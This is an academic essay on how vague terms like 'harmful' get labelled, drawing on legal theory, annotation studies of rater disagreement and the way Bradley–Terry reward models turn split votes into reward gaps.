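Someone who defends a label may mean that it is true, authoritative or fairly adopted. The label "harmful" is true if the reply is harmful, authoritative if whoever issued it had the standing to settle how others must treat the reply, and fair if the procedure behind it gave people their due say. A site owner who decides alone which replies count as harmful gives her moderators an authoritative rule, but not by a fair procedure. A well-run poll of users is fair but binds nobody if she ignores it, and both her rule and the poll can mislabel replies.

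In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), John Rawls distinguished perfect, imperfect and pure procedural justice. In perfect procedural justice, there is an independent standard for the right outcome and a procedure that guarantees it. When two people share a cake, for example, the fair outcome is an equal division, and they can guarantee it by letting one person cut and the other choose. A criminal trial is an example of imperfect procedural justice because it should convict the guilty and acquit the innocent, but no set of rules guarantees that. A lottery is an example of pure procedural justice. It has no independent standard, so any result is fair if the organisers actually followed the procedure.

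The evidence view treats a vote on a borderline reply as evidence of the correct label, so it needs reliable raters. The decision view doesn't, because the vote itself sets the label, as a draw sets the winner of a lottery. But the raters still have to vote. A team that draws the line at 60 minutes by itself cannot justify it by saying that a fair vote might have put it there, just as a lottery organiser cannot give the prize to a friend because the friend might have won.

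The comparison with a lottery holds only for the disputed replies, somewhere in the middle of the series. The clear cases at either end have an independent standard, so a vote on them is like a trial, which can be fair and still reach the wrong verdict. If a panel voted that the 10,000-minute reply was harmless, the label would be wrong however fair the vote was.

### Was whale oil fish oil?

Courts regularly have to decide what a word covers. In the early nineteenth century, New York required inspectors to check all "fish oil" sold in the state, to protect buyers from contaminated oil. In 1818 an inspector, James Maurice, sued Samuel Judd for a penalty of $25 a barrel on three barrels of whale oil that nobody had inspected. Judd replied that whale oil is not fish oil. Samuel Mitchill, a professor of natural history, testified for Judd that "a whale is no more a fish than a man", according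 to the Historical Society of the New York Courts' *Maurice v. Judd, 1818*. Maurice's lawyers presented evidence that people commonly understood "fish oil" to include whale oil. The jury found for Maurice in 15 minutes.

Burnett (2009), who wrote a history of the trial, identifies ordinary New Yorkers, naturalists, whalemen and oil merchants as the four groups whose members could claim to know what a whale was. Each group had a plausible account that suited its occupation. List and colleagues present the dispute as an example of ambiguity, not vagueness, because "fish" had a colloquial sense that covered sea creatures and a scientific sense that excluded whales. This seems right, since nobody was arguing about how fishlike an animal had to be to count as a fish.

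The case still helps to separate the three views. Mitchill treated the question as one about whales, which no vote could change. Maurice's lawyers treated it as one about usage, and a jury of ordinary New Yorkers was reasonable evidence of that. The state legislature then made a decision, limiting the inspections to fish liver oil while Judd was asking for a new trial. The judge inferred that the old law must have covered whale oil, and refused Judd's request. Whale oil no longer needed inspection, although whales had not changed and people presumably still used "fish" in the same ways.

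### The quietest rave

Endicott (1997) discusses a case that depends on vagueness alone in *The Use of Vague Language in Law and Adjudication*. A British law of 1994 lets the police stop a night-time gathering if its music is "likely to cause serious distress to the inhabitants of the locality". Endicott imagines a million organisers in court for refusing to turn their music off. The first tormented all of Shropshire. Each of the others played the same music imperceptibly more quietly than the one before, and the last was listening to "Greensleeves" on a Walkman.

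The court has to convict or acquit each organiser, so at some point it must convict one and acquit the next even though they did practically the same thing. Endicott concludes that the law does not determine where this should happen, and that the judge could do no better than flip a coin. But a judge who refused to give a verdict for that reason would fail in a basic duty, because people need their disputes to end. Endicott thinks this need helps to explain why appeal courts have an odd number of judges and decide by simple majority. Similarly, he argues, 50.6% support in a referendum is virtually the same as 49.4%, yet one wins and the other loses because the voters need a result. On the decision view, a three-to-two vote among raters can settle a label in the same way, even if the narrow margin isn't evidence of anything.

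Some legal theorists have hoped to avoid this kind of discretion with a default. They argue that a claimant loses unless the law clearly supports the claim. Endicott replies with the example of a contract for goods "of satisfactory quality", where the goods are a borderline case. If the buyer paid in advance, the buyer has to sue and would lose. If not, the seller has to sue for the price and would lose. Whether the goods counted as satisfactory would therefore depend on whether the buyer had already paid. A legal system can adopt a default, as many do in criminal law, but that default is another rule that somebody chose. The same is true of a team's policy of leaving a reply up unless it is clearly harmful.

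Endicott's claim that vague laws leave some cases undetermined relies on rejecting epistemicism. Silk (2019), in *Theories of Vagueness and Theories of Law*, answers that theories of vagueness settle much less about law than this suggests. Even if there is an unknowable fact about whether "vehicle" in a park's vehicle ban covers skateboards, a legal system could let judges rule either way when nobody can know the answer. Conversely, a legal system could require judges to proceed as if the original context had fixed a single standard, even if people believe that the meaning of "vehicle" leaves skateboards undecided. Silk adds that a ruling can look equally arbitrary to the public whether there is no answer or only an unknowable one.

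Silk shows only that these combinations are consistent, not that any real legal system works like this. Their consistency means that a labelling team can adopt a line at 60 minutes without first finding out whether the true boundary of "harmful" is at 57. It also means that the decision view doesn't follow from indeterminacy alone. Even if no fact settles the 60-minute reply, the team, or a majority of its raters, may not have the right to settle it.

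### Two ways to instruct raters

*Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks* (Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes descriptive annotation, in which raters give their own opinions, from prescriptive annotation, in which they apply a written rule whether or not they agree with it. Descriptive annotation suits a researcher studying how opinions about hate speech vary, while prescriptive annotation suits a company that wants a filter to enforce its policy.

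They tested the difference by randomly dividing 60 raters into three groups of 20, who all labelled the same 200 tweets as hateful or not. The table shows each group's average agreement and its Fleiss' kappa, which is 0 when raters agree no more than expected by chance and 1 when they agree completely.

| Instructions | Average agreement | Fleiss' kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Say whether you personally feel the post is hateful | 73.9% | 0.20 |
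| Say whether it meets the criteria for hate speech (short definition only) | 72.5% | 0.15 |
| Say whether it meets the criteria for hate speech (detailed guidelines) | 93.7% | 0.78 |

The short definition did not improve agreement, and the raters who received it did not differ systematically from the first group in which posts they disagreed about. Röttger and colleagues infer that people with little guidance fall back on their own views. The detailed guidelines increased agreement greatly, but this doesn't show that they define hate speech correctly, since raters would probably have agreed even more if they had been instructed to call every tweet with a question mark hateful.

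Descriptive annotation is a kind of survey. Röttger and colleagues think there is no single objective truth about what is hateful, and that reducing a survey of opinions to a majority label defeats its purpose. So they do not treat the results as a measurement of what makes labels correct, though someone who holds the constitution view could.

In prescriptive annotation, the team makes its main decision when it writes the rule, before the raters vote. Once it has adopted the 60-minute rule, there is a fact, independent of the raters' votes, about whether a given reply falls under it. The majority is then evidence of what the rule implies, much as on the evidence view, and Condorcet's reasoning can apply. If the raters split, a rater has made a mistake or the rule has a gap. The raters' vote is itself a decision only if the team asks them where the line should be, or lets their majority fill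 a gap in the rule.

Röttger and colleagues complain that most projects have not chosen between the two approaches. The resulting datasets are neither usable surveys of opinion nor consistent applications of one standard.

### Asking the public about the rules

Members of the public could help write the rules as well as apply them. OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) reports an early attempt. About 1,000 people in 19 countries, roughly a third of them in the United States, ranked four possible chatbot responses to each of a series of prompts and explained their choices. OpenAI had one of its models rank the same responses according to the Model Spec, which sets out how the company wants its models to behave. The participants agreed with the model's ranking about 80% of the time. They disagreed mostly about political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and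 conspiracy theories. Researchers turned these disagreements into proposals for changing the Model Spec, and OpenAI's internal reviewers adopted some, postponed others and set the rest aside.

OpenAI consulted the participants, but they never saw the final proposals. The company kept the authority to decide because people who judge one response at a time may not consider what would happen if millions of users received similar ones, for example in a campaign of political manipulation. OpenAI also acknowledges that a process with many automated steps may not be legitimate enough, because those steps can be hard to interpret.

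Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues (2026), in *CoVal*, used the same study to examine why people preferred one response to another. Participants rated criteria for a good response from −10 (avoid this) to 10 (do this), and could add their own. The full collection has about 15 criteria per prompt, some of which conflict. On a question about the economic advantages of polygyny in rural Senegal, one criterion was to avoid religious commentary and another was to include relevant Islamic context. The researchers also made a shorter version that keeps up to four highly rated, compatible criteria per prompt, and it contains neither of these two. They say the shorter version often reflects the dominant perspectives among the participants.

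A follow-up study tested whether the criteria could predict how people would rank new responses. With either version of the criteria, individual participants preferred the higher-scoring response a little over 60% of the time. The scores matched the crowd's combined ranking on about 75% of pairs. A rule drawn from a crowd's opinions can therefore fit the combined judgement noticeably better than the individual judgements that went into it.

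Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, mostly explains why a model should behave in certain ways instead of listing standalone rules, although it keeps firm rules for some high-stakes cases. This choice concerns the form of the guidance, whereas OpenAI's exercises concern who contributes to the rules. The constitution differs from OpenAI's Model Spec only in degree, since OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* describes a mixture of background values and explicit rules, with a process for revising them. An explanation such as "needless distress is bad for people" can guide a model in situations that nobody foresaw, but it doesn't determine whether a cutoff should be 60 minutes or 61. Whoever applies the explanation has to make that choice, just as a judge does when applying the words "serious distress".

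### Is every line arbitrary?

Someone whose reply was hidden because it upset its reader for 60 minutes can complain that the site left up an almost identical reply that upset its reader for 59. Endicott answers that not every reason for calling a decision arbitrary is a good objection to it. People may mean that nothing constrained the decision, that it treated like cases differently, or that nobody could have predicted it. He thinks that vague laws make some such decisions unavoidable and that these decisions need not be wrong. On his view, a decision is objectionably arbitrary if it departs from the reasons for having the law. A site that hid every reply posted on a Tuesday would be at fault in this way, but a site that hides replies that upset their readers for 60 minutes or more is not, as long as it is trying to spare people long periods of upset.

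By this test, a more precise rule can be more arbitrary. The law on raves could have specified a number of decibels at a certain distance for a certain number of minutes, but it would then have covered some concerts that bothered nobody, or missed some that kept a whole village awake. The 60-minute rule also hides a reply that causes an hour of mild irritation and leaves up one that causes half an hour of terror. Speed limits are likewise too low for some drivers and too high for others, but people accept them because they can know the limit in advance. A team has to judge whether predictability is worth as much to its users.

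The team can also make the line matter less. Williams observes that people can treat something as red to a degree, for instance by offering 95p for a borderline apple when they would pay a pound for a red one. A site could similarly show a reply to fewer people the longer it is likely to upset them, so that a minute more or less makes little difference. This won't work for all-or-nothing measures, such as closing someone's account.

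### Rules that are themselves vague

Endicott opens his thesis with a Canadian regulation that forbids people to catch a bullfrog in certain places unless its tibia is at least five centimetres long. The drafters may have been trying to avoid a vague phrase like "large bullfrog". But a curved tibia might measure four centimetres with a ruler and six with a tape, and a frog might have one tibia above the limit and one below. The 60-minute rule has similar problems. A reply might upset its reader for 50 minutes, then for another 15 when the reader remembers it at bedtime. The team could add a clause about interruptions, but that clause would have borderline cases too, as we would expect from higher-order vagueness.

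A rule can be worth having even if it leaves some borderline cases. The detailed guidelines in Röttger and colleagues' experiment greatly reduced disagreement but did not eliminate it. For the remaining cases, the team needs someone whose decision is final. Endicott imagines two courts that can each overturn the other's judgments, and so could go on correcting each other for ever without settling any dispute. The person who makes the final decision may sometimes apply the rule badly, but adding more appeals would not remove the gaps in the rule.

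### Who votes, and who loses

If a fair procedure is what justifies a label, the team has to explain why these people took part and not others, especially since a different pool of raters could produce a different majority. The decision view requires people who are entitled to a say, rather than reliable judges or a representative sample of speakers, and the obvious candidates are those whom the rule will affect. Röttger and colleagues mention a project that asked women journalists to label harassment aimed at them. But the rule also affects people whose posts might be removed, and the idea of a fair vote doesn't determine how much each group should count. Another vote to settle this would raise the same question about who could take part.

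Even a perfectly chosen electorate can treat a minority badly. Suppose 60% of a site's users have a threshold of 240 minutes and 40% have a threshold of 60. Majority rule sets the line at 240, so the minority is outvoted on all 180 replies from 60 to 239 minutes. If the two groups differ in the same way about insults, threats and jokes, the same people will be outvoted every time, even though each vote looks fair on its own.

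A lottery would give the minority a better chance. The team could pick one user at random and adopt that user's threshold for the whole series. The minority would then have a 40% chance of getting its threshold, and the labels would be consistent because they came from one person. Drawing a new user for each reply would share the losses more evenly, but it might hide the 60-minute reply and leave up the 100-minute one. The team could also let users choose their own settings, and OpenAI mentions that future work could define several defaults for people with different values. This suits replies that upset only the person who reads them, but it does not help someone whose secret other users can still see.

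Williams explains why a convention is sometimes not enough. In an apple-sorting plant, the local rule can settle which apples count as large, because little is at stake beyond consistency. Williams then imagines that a criminal divides into two people. Wales punishes whichever one the police catch first, and Scotland punishes the one who continues the original person's life more closely. Each country has a settled convention, but we can still ask whether it is right to imprison the person it selects, because moral considerations come first when so much is at stake.

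A majority can perhaps decide when to hide a blunt reply, much as it could decide how to sort apples, but whether a group of people must put up with daily abuse is a different kind of question. Supporters of the decision view can therefore accept that some rules are wrong even if people adopted them fairly. They then need a moral argument, not based on counting votes, about which questions a majority may settle.

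### "Harmful" and "harmful under our rule"

After the vote, the dataset probably contains just the word "harmful", and anyone who hasn't seen the rule will read it in the ordinary sense. Redefining a word does not change the things it describes. In an example Silk discusses, horses would still have four legs if people called tails "legs". Likewise, if the team moved its line from 60 to 90 minutes, the site could report a fall in harmful replies that was entirely due to the new definition.

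Williams describes how a rule for counting things as large might sometimes settle whether they are large. If a plant counts apples over 15 centimetres as large, and nothing else bears on the question, workers there may be correct to believe that a 16-centimetre apple is large, and on MacFarlane's approach this can be enough to make the belief true. But if people may count something either way, Williams draws no conclusion about whether the word applies. Williams also raises the possibility that it is wrong to count anyone as "nerdy", because doing so belittles them, even though some people fit the description. A rule about how to treat things is therefore not always a guide to what is true of them, and "harmful" has too many moral consequences for us to assume that a rule for applying it would be.

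The simplest precaution is to give the label a name that states the rule, such as "upsets the reader for 60 minutes or more". Röttger and colleagues point out that written guidelines let outsiders see which belief a dataset encodes and challenge it. This works only while the guidelines stay with the data, and people who reuse a dataset may copy only the labels. A team also has a motive to keep the word "harmful". Users told that their reply broke the 60-minute rule can ask why the limit is 60, whereas "your reply was harmful" sounds like a finding about what they did.

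## What rating experiments show about disputed harm cases

Unlike the five raters of the blunt replies, real people change their minds, even about ordinary words. McCloskey and Glucksberg (1978), in *Natural categories*, asked 30 students 540 questions about what belongs in a category, such as whether an apple is a fruit or bookends are furniture, and repeated the questions about a month later. The students agreed with one another and with their own earlier answers about typical members, such as chairs as furniture, and about unrelated things, such as cucumbers as furniture. They disagreed with one another about the cases in between, and often contradicted their own earlier answers. According to Verheyen, White and Égré (2019), in *Revealing Criterial Vagueness in Inconsistencies*, 17% of the answers went against the majority and 12% changed between sessions. A later replication found 19%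 and 10%.

A majority can depend on the day of the vote as well as on who votes. People may change their answers because a word is vague, but they may also do so because they are careless.

### What each explanation predicts

If the third rater's threshold drifts from 60 minutes to 70 between two sessions, the rater's answers change only on the ten replies from 60 to 69 minutes. A careless rater who gives the wrong answer 6.4% of the time, whatever the reply, would change about 12% of answers, the same share as the students in 1978. But this rater would change answers on the one-minute reply as often as on the 60-minute one. The overall rate of change is therefore little help in telling a drifting threshold from carelessness. The location of the changes is more useful, and in 1978 they fell mostly in the middle.

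Hampton, in *Concepts and Natural Language*, derives predictions of this kind about how people judge whether a tomato is a fruit. If 60% of people firmly believe it is and 40% firmly deny it, they will disagree with each other, but each will answer consistently and confidently. If they are guessing because they don't know enough about tomatoes, they will also waver and lack confidence. The table applies the same approach to harm and adds two tests: whether raters put texts in the same order, and whether they cite the same evidence.

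| Explanation | The same rater, asked again | Order of severity | Evidence cited |
|---|---|---|---|
| Careless error | Changes answers, even on clear cases | Reversals without a pattern | Often irrelevant |
| Missing facts | May change until someone supplies the facts | Depends on what each rater assumes | The same words, with different assumptions |
| Ambiguity | Stable, unless the rater switches meaning | Differs between meanings | Often different features of the text |
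| Moral disagreement | Mostly stable | Often differs | The same facts, with different importance |
| Vagueness | May change near the rater's threshold | The same, if only one dimension varies | The same |

These tendencies have exceptions. A rater with a fixed threshold never wavers, even though the word is vague. Vagueness can also make raters disagree about how to rank cases, when nothing settles how to weigh a long upset against an intense one. The hardest case is a moral view that affects only where someone draws the line, because none of the three tests can distinguish it from a strict use of the word.

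### Asking the same people again

Hampton describes a model, developed with two colleagues, that explains disagreement and wavering together. Each person has a threshold, but compares things with it imperfectly. The probability of a "yes" is

1 / (1 + *e*^(−*α*(*β* − *θ*)))

where *β* is the item's position on the scale, *θ* is the person's threshold, and a larger *α* makes the probability rise more steeply. At the threshold, the person says "yes" half the time, so two separate answers will differ half the time. When *α*(*β* − *θ*) is 2, the probability of a "yes" is 88% and two answers differ in 21% of cases. When it is 4, they differ in less than 4%. The researchers fitted the model to about 48,000 answers from 250 people, and it gave roughly the right amounts of both disagreement and wavering. People who were strict about one category also tended, weakly, to be strict about others.

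Hampton and two other colleagues tested whether people waver because they imagine a different situation each time. They gave groups different reasons for sorting things into categories. One group, for example, imagined advising a government agency on tax and import rules, and another imagined organising a search engine. Overall, supplying a context reduced neither disagreement nor inconsistency. This counts against the idea that unstated contexts cause most of the variation, although people told to imagine a tax office may still differ over how strict it should be.

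Raters may change an answer without changing their threshold for applying a term. Verheyen and colleagues asked 60 students the same 132 questions twice, a month apart. The students changed 16% of their answers about ordinary categories such as sports, and 19% about improvised ones such as things to rescue from a burning house. Only eight items had no changed answers, and all eight were clear members of their categories, such as hammers among tools and people among things to rescue from a burning house.

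The researchers then used a statistical model to sort the students into two groups for each category, by the criterion they seemed to be using. For example, one student might count an activity as a sport because it is physically demanding, and another because it has rules and competition. In at least one category, 73% of the students changed groups between sessions. The model assigns each student to the more probable group, so a few changed answers might have moved some of them. Even so, people who stop calling darts a sport may have switched criteria rather than raised their threshold on the same one, so retesting alone cannot rule out ambiguity.

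Few datasets about chatbots include repeated questions. In *Position*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) found some in PRISM, a collection in which people scored chatbot responses from 1 to 100. They examined 44 cases in which one person's scores for the same response to the same prompt differed by at least 15 points. They attributed 25 of these to the person having no real opinion, 14 to opinions formed on the spot, four to confusion or inattention, and one to a sincere but unsettled view.

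One person scored the same polite response to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100, though it hardly seems a borderline case of a good response. Another gave 87 and then 54 to a noncommittal answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model, which could seem balanced or evasive depending on the day. That looks more like ambiguity about what makes an answer good, though a shifting threshold could also explain it. The researchers classified the 44 cases by their own reading of each, and selected them because the scores differed. The cases show that people waver for reasons other than vagueness, but not how often each reason applies to judgements of harm.

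### Agreeing on the order but not the cut-off

Verheyen and Storms (2013), in *A Mixture Approach to Vagueness and Ambiguity*, separated vagueness from ambiguity by looking at the order in which people accept items into a category. If everyone judges sports by physical effort, some people may accept both hiking and darts, some only hiking, and some neither, but nobody should accept only darts except by mistake. People who judge by rules and competition should accept darts before hiking. If many people accept only hiking and many others accept only darts, no single scale with different thresholds can explain their answers.

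Verheyen and Storms applied a model based on this idea to 250 students' answers about eight categories. The model looks for groups of students who order the items differently. It treats differences between groups as ambiguity and differences within a group as vagueness. In at least four categories, the students fell into two groups. A team could use the method on harm labels because it doesn't require knowing the criteria in advance. But raters with different moral views would also order texts differently, and the model would classify this as ambiguity.

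*DisaBench* (Kim, Tanase and Mallon, 2026) provides some of the best evidence that raters rank harms in a similar order. It is a Microsoft study of how chatbots respond to prompts about disability, such as a question about how a blind person can cook an egg. Four raters, who between them had experience of several kinds of disability, scored 175 prompts from 1 to 5 for harmfulness. The raters' individual median scores ranged from 2 to 4. But when the researchers grouped the prompts into 12 kinds of harm, the raters ranked the groups almost identically, with a rank correlation (*ρ*) of 0.99, where 1 means identical rankings.

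People who share an order but have different thresholds would produce this result. So would people who hold the same opinions but use the scores differently, as in Morreau's example of the lenient and strict teachers. But the correlation applies only to the 12 kinds of harm, and two people can rank those alike while disagreeing about many individual prompts. Agreement on individual prompts was 0.63, on a measure where 1 means the raters always agreed. Each rater also gave the highest scores to harms close to their own experience of disability, which suggests they differed in knowledge or values as well as thresholds.

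In a separate task, three language models answered each prompt, and two of the raters labelled each of the 525 responses as harmful or safe. They disagreed on 143 and labelled 17.5% of the other 382 harmful. A fifth rater then settled the disputes, calling 57 of the responses harmful and 86 safe, which brought the overall rate to 23.6%. The rate would have been 12.8% if this rater had called every disputed response safe, and 40% if they had called every one harmful. The reported harm rate therefore depended heavily on one person, who had experience of testing AI systems for failures but not of living with a disability.

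Raters agreed least about pity and about responses that ignored a disability when it mattered. With the same instructions, they agreed much more about physical harm. Kim and colleagues infer that disabled people themselves disagree about what counts as harm in the first two cases. If so, moral disagreement is at least as likely an explanation as vagueness. Nobody labelled the same response twice, so the study also cannot rule out carelessness.

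In a larger study, *PluriHarms*, Li, Mire and colleagues (2026) had 100 raters score each of 150 prompts from 0 to 100. They set a question about the weather in Seattle at 0 and one about trafficking children at 100, and told raters to use their own values in between. To find borderline cases, they had a language model write 11 versions of each of 5,692 requests, from harmless to plainly harmful. A program then chose the 150 prompts from these versions, mostly from the middle of the range.

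The intended level of harm correlated with the average rating at 0.59, and raters disagreed most in the middle and upper-middle of the range. This resembles the 1978 pattern. The scale itself may explain part of the pattern, because an average near 0 or 100 requires nearly all raters to give similar scores. Some of the disagreement probably also came from missing facts. For example, one disputed prompt asks which objects the academic literature most often documents in self-harm. A rater who imagines a researcher asking this may score it much lower than one who imagines somebody in danger.

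Li and colleagues also tried to predict the ratings. Features of the prompts, such as whether they involved harm to children, explained about 27% of the variation. The raters' backgrounds and psychological traits explained about 2%, or 7% when the researchers allowed traits to act in combination. People who had seen more abuse online gave higher ratings on average, while male, liberal and more educated raters gave lower ones. Some traits also changed how much weight raters gave to particular kinds of harm, such as harm to children. Differences in threshold alone should affect every kind of harm in much the same way, so these effects, though small, suggest that the raters differed in values as well as in strictness. Each rater scored each prompt only once, so we can't tell how many of the 15,000 ratings raters would have repeated.

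### Removing the inconsistent raters

In April 2026, Ghafouri and colleagues reanalysed the PluriHarms ratings and reported that removing the most inconsistent raters changed the majority harm label on 18.6% of prompts. The details of their calculation support a smaller number. They also give less reason than the reported figure would to think that much of the apparent disagreement about harm comes from people who have no settled view.

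1. They sorted the prompts into themes, such as privacy and self-harm.
2. For each rater, they measured how widely the ratings varied within a theme, compared with random selections of that rater's ratings.
3. They divided the raters into a more consistent half and a less consistent half.
4. They repeatedly drew five raters, from everybody or from one half, and labelled a prompt harmful if most of the five scored it above 50.

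Removing the less consistent half of the raters changed the label on 17 of the 150 prompts, or 11.3%. Drawing only from that half changed it on 11. The reported 18.6% seems to come from adding the two, since 28 of 150 is 18.7%.

Raters classed as "inconsistent" did not necessarily contradict themselves. Someone who scores a general question about self-harm at 10 and a request for detailed methods at 90 has widely varying ratings within one theme, but may be distinguishing carefully between different prompts. The more consistent half also gave ratings 13.2 points higher on average, so removing the others made the panel stricter. A stricter panel calls more prompts harmful even if nobody on the original panel was confused. Ghafouri and colleagues interpret the difference as a sign that unstable judgements lean towards leniency, but the ratings fit equally well with the two groups having different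 thresholds for harm.

Their comparison of similar prompts is stronger evidence of instability. For three pairs of prompts that they considered equivalent in meaning, the same rater's scores differed by more than 30 points in 16.7% of 281 comparisons. One rater gave 100 to a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety controls and 0 to a reworded version of the same request. In four other pairs, one prompt seemed clearly worse, but raters scored it more than 15 points below the other in 7.9% of 392 comparisons. One rater scored a story about children teasing and poking a cat at 100, and a more graphic story of prolonged abuse at 6.

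A slightly different threshold can't plausibly explain a reversal of 94 points, and carelessness or confusion about the scale is more likely. The smaller differences are harder to interpret, because one researcher decided which prompts were equivalent and a rater might have seen a difference between them. The seven pairs show that error and wording affect harm ratings, but they are too few to show how much of the disagreement across all 150 prompts comes from either.

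### Citing the same words for different labels

Muhumuza and colleagues tested for carelessness in another way, using the words that HateXplain's raters marked as reasons for their labels. In 73.1% of the pairs where one rater chose "hate speech" and the other chose "offensive", the words both raters marked made up at least 30% of the words either marked. This standard is fairly loose, since two raters who each mark ten words meet it with only five in common.

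The average overlap was 59% for pairs of raters who chose different labels and 57% for pairs who chose the same one, a difference small enough to be due to chance. Raters who disagreed about the label therefore seem to have shared about as much evidence as raters who agreed. If the disagreements came mainly from inattentive reading, we would expect less overlap between raters who chose different labels.

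Muhumuza and colleagues accept that one rater in a two-to-one split may still have misread the post. If a short post contains a slur, everyone is likely to mark it, even a rater who missed that the writer was quoting someone else. Overlap in what raters mark doesn't rule out ambiguity either, because one rater may reserve "hate speech" for attacks on a group while another uses it for any extreme abuse, and both could mark the same slur. In the abstract on the conference website, Muhumuza and colleagues attribute the disagreement to "different values", but in the full paper they say only that the pattern is consistent with different thresholds, which could have cultural or purely individual causes.

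The pattern of disagreement gives some support to the threshold explanation. Raters split on 68% of posts whose majority label was "offensive", compared with 51% for "hate speech" and 36% for "normal". If the labels lie on one scale from "normal" to "hate speech", "offensive" is in the middle and has a disputed boundary on each side, so raters should disagree about it most.

In the same study, programs trained to predict the majority label were right on about 80% of the posts on which all three raters agreed, but on only about 58% of the disputed ones. Almost any cause of disagreement would produce a gap like this, so the gap doesn't show why raters disagree. Suppose 60% of all potential raters would call a post hate speech and 40% would call it offensive. When three of them split two to one, the majority label will be "hate speech" in exactly 60% of cases, so even a program given the percentages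 could do no better than 60%. The calculation is the same whether the 40% are careless, have higher thresholds or hold different moral views.

### Raters who would accept either answer

All three tests can mislead if a rater would have accepted more than one label. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2025) compares forms that make raters choose a single answer with forms that let them select every answer they find reasonable. On a single-answer form, the recorded answer depends on which answers the rater finds reasonable, whether the rater makes a slip, and how the rater chooses when several answers seem reasonable.

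Even if no rater makes a mistake, votes on a form that allows only one answer do not show which answers raters found reasonable. For example, in one panel of 100, 60 members might accept only "harmful" and the other 40 only "not harmful". In a second panel of 100, all the members might accept both answers, and 60 might happen to choose "harmful". Both panels vote 60 to 40, but only the first panel's members actually disagree. Guerdan and colleagues prove that the form has to provide an answer for each combination that raters might accept, such as "maybe" for people who find both "yes" and "no" reasonable.

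Researchers used five language models as substitute raters for Civil Comments, a collection of online comments rated for toxicity, and checked how often each model's decisions about which comments to filter would match the human ones. The available data combine "not toxic" and "hard to say", so some raters in that group might also have accepted "toxic", and the results depended on how many would have. If 20% of the answers in the combined group came from such raters, Claude 3.5 Sonnet was the best of the five and matched 68% of decisions. If the share was 30%, Sonnet matched only 55% and Mistral Small matched 84%.

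The 20% and 30% were assumptions, because nobody had asked the raters. The exercise therefore shows that forced answers can change which model looks best, but it does not show how many raters were forced to choose. Accepting both labels also would not prove that a comment was borderline. A rater might accept both because the word has two meanings, or because the comment would be toxic in one culture but not in another.

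Adding an "unsure" option may not make raters more consistent either. In experiments Hampton reported in 2008, some people had to judge statements such as "an olive is a fruit" "true" or "false", while others could answer "definitely true", "definitely false" or "unsure". Everyone answered again two weeks later. People who had the "unsure" option changed their definite answers just as often as the others switched between "true" and "false". This fits higher-order vagueness, since the line between "definitely true" and "unsure" seems no more stable than the one between "true" and "false". But ordinary slips could also have caused some of the changes.

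A better experiment on harm would combine these methods. Researchers could describe every reply fully, fix one meaning of "harmful", vary only how long the upset lasts, shuffle the replies and repeat the questions a month later. Raters would mark every label they found acceptable and give their reasons. If they agreed on the order of the replies from least to most harmful and wavered only over those in the middle, slips, missing facts and ambiguity would be poor explanations for the wavering. To find out whether moral views affected where raters drew the line, researchers would still have to ask them why they drew it there, and many might not know.

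### Two theories that predict the same answers

Even a perfect result from this experiment would not decide between epistemicism and supervaluationism. Both theories lead us to expect careful people to disagree and waver in the middle of the series. The experiment would record where people say "harmful", but the theories differ on whether a further fact makes some of those answers true.

Matthews (2018), in *The Experimental Approach to Vagueness*, is more hopeful about experiments in general. He argues that evidence about how people use language should matter to theories of vagueness, because those theories partly describe that use. But he finds that several well-known experiments failed to support their conclusions, because the researchers had no strong reason to associate a particular theory with a particular pattern of answers. A theory about truth predicts answers only with an added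 account of what people should believe if the theory is correct. For supervaluationism, Matthews thinks the best account is that people should suspend judgement about borderline cases. An epistemicist can recommend the same, since people have good reason to suspend judgement about what they can't know.

Hampton describes an experiment by Sam Alxatib and Jeffry Pelletier in which people judged statements about five men of different heights. For men of borderline height, 54% of the judgements accepted that the man was "tall and not tall". Epistemicists and supervaluationists both count that statement as false, so both have to explain why people accept it. The result may support rival theories, but it doesn't favour either of these two over the other.

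Researchers could also ask people directly whether a disputed case has a correct answer. In a study by Charles Kalish that Hampton discusses, two visitors to a zoo disagree about what kind of animal they see, and participants had to say whether a fact would settle the matter or both visitors could be right. Participants were more likely to treat questions about animals as matters of fact than questions about man-made things, though a substantial minority thought even classifying animals could be a matter of opinion. A similar survey about the 60-minute reply would show what people believe about harm. But if every rater said that both labels could be right, an epistemicist could answer that the raters had mistaken their own ignorance for the absence of a fact.

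## What reward models learn from split judgements

Preference data can reflect a disagreement about where "harmful" begins even if no rater uses the word. Suppose a novelist asks a chatbot what is wrong with her first chapter. A blunt reply would tell her exactly what to fix but upset her for 60 minutes, while a gentle reply would be vaguer but not upset her. Five raters are asked which reply is better. Three pick the gentle one because they think 60 minutes of upset is harmful, and two pick the blunt one because it is more useful. The developer then has to turn the three-to-two vote into scores.

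### The Bradley–Terry model

The usual method is a formula that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a book on this kind of training, treats it as the standard basis for a reward model. Each reply gets a reward *r*, and the chance that a rater picks reply A over reply B depends only on the difference between their rewards:

probability of picking A = 1 / (1 + *e*^(−(*r*_A − *r*_B)))

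The right-hand side is the logistic function of the difference in rewards. Equal rewards give a probability of 50%, a difference of 1 gives 73%, and a difference of 3 gives 95%. Training adjusts the rewards to make the raters' recorded choices as probable as possible.

Let *p* be the model's probability that a rater picks the gentle reply. The probability of three votes for the gentle reply and two for the blunt one is proportional to *p*³(1 − *p*)², which is highest when *p* is 0.6. The odds are then 0.6/0.4 = 1.5, so the gentle reply's reward is higher than the blunt one's by ln(1.5), or about 0.41. A four-to-one vote would give a gap of ln(4), or about 1.39.

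If the team replaces the five votes with the majority label, "gentle is better", the probability of that single record is *p*, which rises as the gap widens. Training measures the misfit as −ln(*p*), which is 0.51 at a gap of 0.41, 0.31 at a gap of 1, 0.05 at a gap of 3 and 0.007 at a gap of 5. The misfit never reaches zero, so a wider gap always reduces it further. A unanimous vote has the same effect, so the model's training no longer reflects the difference between a three-to-two vote and a five-to-nothing one. In practice, the gap stops growing for other reasons, such as a penalty on large rewards, the end of training or the need to fit other comparisons.

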